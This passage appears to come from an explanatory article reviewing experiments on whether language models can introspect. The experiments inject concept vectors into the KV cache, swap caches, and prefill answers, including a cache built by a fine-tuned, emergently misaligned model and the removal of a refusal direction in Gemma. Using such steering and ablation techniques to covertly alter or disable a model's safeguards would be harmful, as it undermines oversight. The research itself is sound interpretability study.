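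Comparing prompts gives better evidence. Without the document, the same injection moved the answer to the same question by only about 0.4 in log-odds. With a poetic text about attention in place of the document, "yes" started at 47% and the injection lowered it. The injection therefore can't be pushing every answer towards "yes" by a fixed amount. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors, which counts against generic noise as the explanation. But with some documents, the answers to the misconception questions moved more than the answer to the question about injection, so uncertainty may still account for part of the effect.

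*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that a bias towards "yes" explained all of the apparent detection in Llama-3.1-8B. To avoid yes-or-no answers, the experimenters also added one concept vector to two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which sentence had the stronger injection. The model could identify the stronger one when they added the vector in the first few layers but not in late ones, and it did better when the strengths differed more. Since the vector acted only on the sentences, information about its strength also had to reach the answer through the cache.

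### Could the model name the concept?

To test whether the trace identifies the concept, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, in shuffled order, and asked for the number of the injected one. They read the answer at layer 62 with the logit lens, not from the output. A tendency to say "bread" wouldn't help the model answer correctly, because the answer is a digit and the digit for each concept changes with each shuffle.

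The measure of success was mutual information, which is how much can be learned about the injected concept from the prediction. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, roughly equivalent to narrowing nine options down to three. The worst gave 0.52 bits.

The average combines very different results for different concepts. With the document on introspection, the readout chose "programming" 99.7% of the time when that concept was injected, but also in 43% of all trials. It chose "love" 39% of the time when that concept was injected and 5% of the time overall. It almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

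The cache therefore contains information about the particular concept, and this information reaches the position where the model answers. The model may still be unable to report it. Identification was best under a prompt where yes-or-no detection was no better than chance, so here too the model had information that it didn't use in its answer.

### How the wording changed the result

The 24 prompts combined four descriptions of the injection with five documents or none. An accurate description was not the most effective. When the prompt said only that the researcher could make a concept more salient, and asked whether one seemed salient now, accuracy was 68% without a document and 84% with meaningless filler text. Falsely saying that the researcher had fine-tuned the weights also gave 84% when combined with the document on introspection. The model evidently couldn't tell what kind of change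 had been made.

The filler may have worked simply because the documents were part of the first message, so adding any document also added many altered entries to the cache. The question about salience is also easier to answer without self-knowledge, since a model primed with bread could say "yes" just because bread is prominent.

Results varied just as much between models. The next table shows accuracy with the accurate description.

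| Model | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

On Llama, the document made the model claim an injection in 97% of the trials that had none.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried swapping caches between models. They built the first turn's cache with a version of the 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned into emergent misalignment, then questioned the original model. The researchers don't count the result as detection, because the probability of "yes" rose by 0.8 points on the questions about injection and by 11.9 on the debatable ones. A model can apparently run on another model's cache without being able to report the swap.

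### Words put in the model's mouth

The abstract in the document came from Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025. In the paper's best-known experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named an injected concept in about 20% of trials, with no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey kept adding the concept's vector while the model answered, so this result doesn't depend on the cache alone.

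Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a cache test. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in a random word such as "bread" as the model's reply. Developers call this a prefilled answer, which is unrelated to the prefill phase. When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model usually said it was an accident. But when Lindsey added the "bread" vector at the tokens of the earlier sentence, the model called the word an accident less often and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it.

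As a control, Lindsey added the vector for an unrelated word to check that the injected concept had to match the reply. Adding the matching vector after the reply had no similar effect. The model's judgement therefore depends on what it stored before the reply, and Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word with its earlier intention.

The result doesn't require an intention, however. If the altered entries make the sentence seem partly about bread, "bread" becomes a sensible reply to it. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence word for word, but copying a sentence and choosing a word associated with it may rely on different layers.

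In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and describe it, and began its answer with "Haggis is". The model then had to judge whether the answer had been prefilled. Just before the verdict, they replaced the cached keys and values of the user's message with those from a request to describe haggis. Across five topics, this swap lowered the probability of the verdict "prefilled" from 0.56–0.99 to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the rest. The reverse swap made the model judge answers it had chosen freely to be prefilled in all eight topics tested, but only when the swap started at the right moment.

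This is strong evidence that the verdict depends on cached entries, since the answer was unchanged. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret those entries as a stored intention. But the new entries also came from a message containing the word "haggis", so the model could reach the same verdict by comparing the answer with the apparent request. A fairer test would change the intended food while keeping the words of the request the same.

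### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, with no false positives in 30 and 50 control trials, respectively. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named the wrong concept, 75% of its answers were "apple."

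When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the injected concept much less often for injections in later layers. Continued steering had apparently been making the model produce that word. They argue that the concept readout in *Latent Introspection* shows only that the effects of steering persist in the cache, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

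Some of the control results count against any claim of self-knowledge. At many layers, Qwen reported detecting an injection in a different model as often as in itself. Even at a layer and strength where this bias was low, it reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often than that.

Training affects what a model will report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The instruction-tuned version had no false positives but detected only 10.8% of injections at the strength tested. Removing the direction in its vectors that drives refusals raised detection to 63.8% and false positives to 7.3%.

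The experimenters traced detection in Gemma to features that normally favour the answer "no" and that an injection suppresses. Similar features might explain why the signal fades in the last layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but nobody has looked for them there. The Gemma circuit relies mainly on feed-forward networks, and disabling whole attention layers had little effect. Information from a cache injection has to arrive through attention, so at least part of its route must differ from the one in Gemma.

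### Does the model know its own state?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model's report must depend on internal states that the input doesn't reveal, and the model must represent those states as its own, not merely be affected by them. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector is unusually long would meet the first condition but not the second.

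One experiment tested whether models recognise an injection or only notice something odd. Some trials injected a concept, and others changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported the changed prompt as an injected thought. They still couldn't reliably tell the two apart when given separate options for a changed prompt and changed activations. Llama mostly chose changed activations, while Qwen mostly chose no change.

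Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a prompt also changes internal states, so a model might have access to a state but be wrong about its source. Singh and colleagues agree that recognising the source isn't the same as introspection, and they don't conclude that models lack introspection. But an experiment can't establish self-monitoring unless it can distinguish it from a reaction to unusual input.

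The evidence firmly supports the first claim, since the injected concept was partly readable under all 24 prompts. It supports the second for some models and prompts, because changing only cached entries changed the answer. It doesn't establish the third, because a model that reads a lingering concept and answers accordingly would produce the same results. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim no more than this. Adding the obsessive prompt to their protocol could show whether an injection leaves a different trace from text about the same concept.
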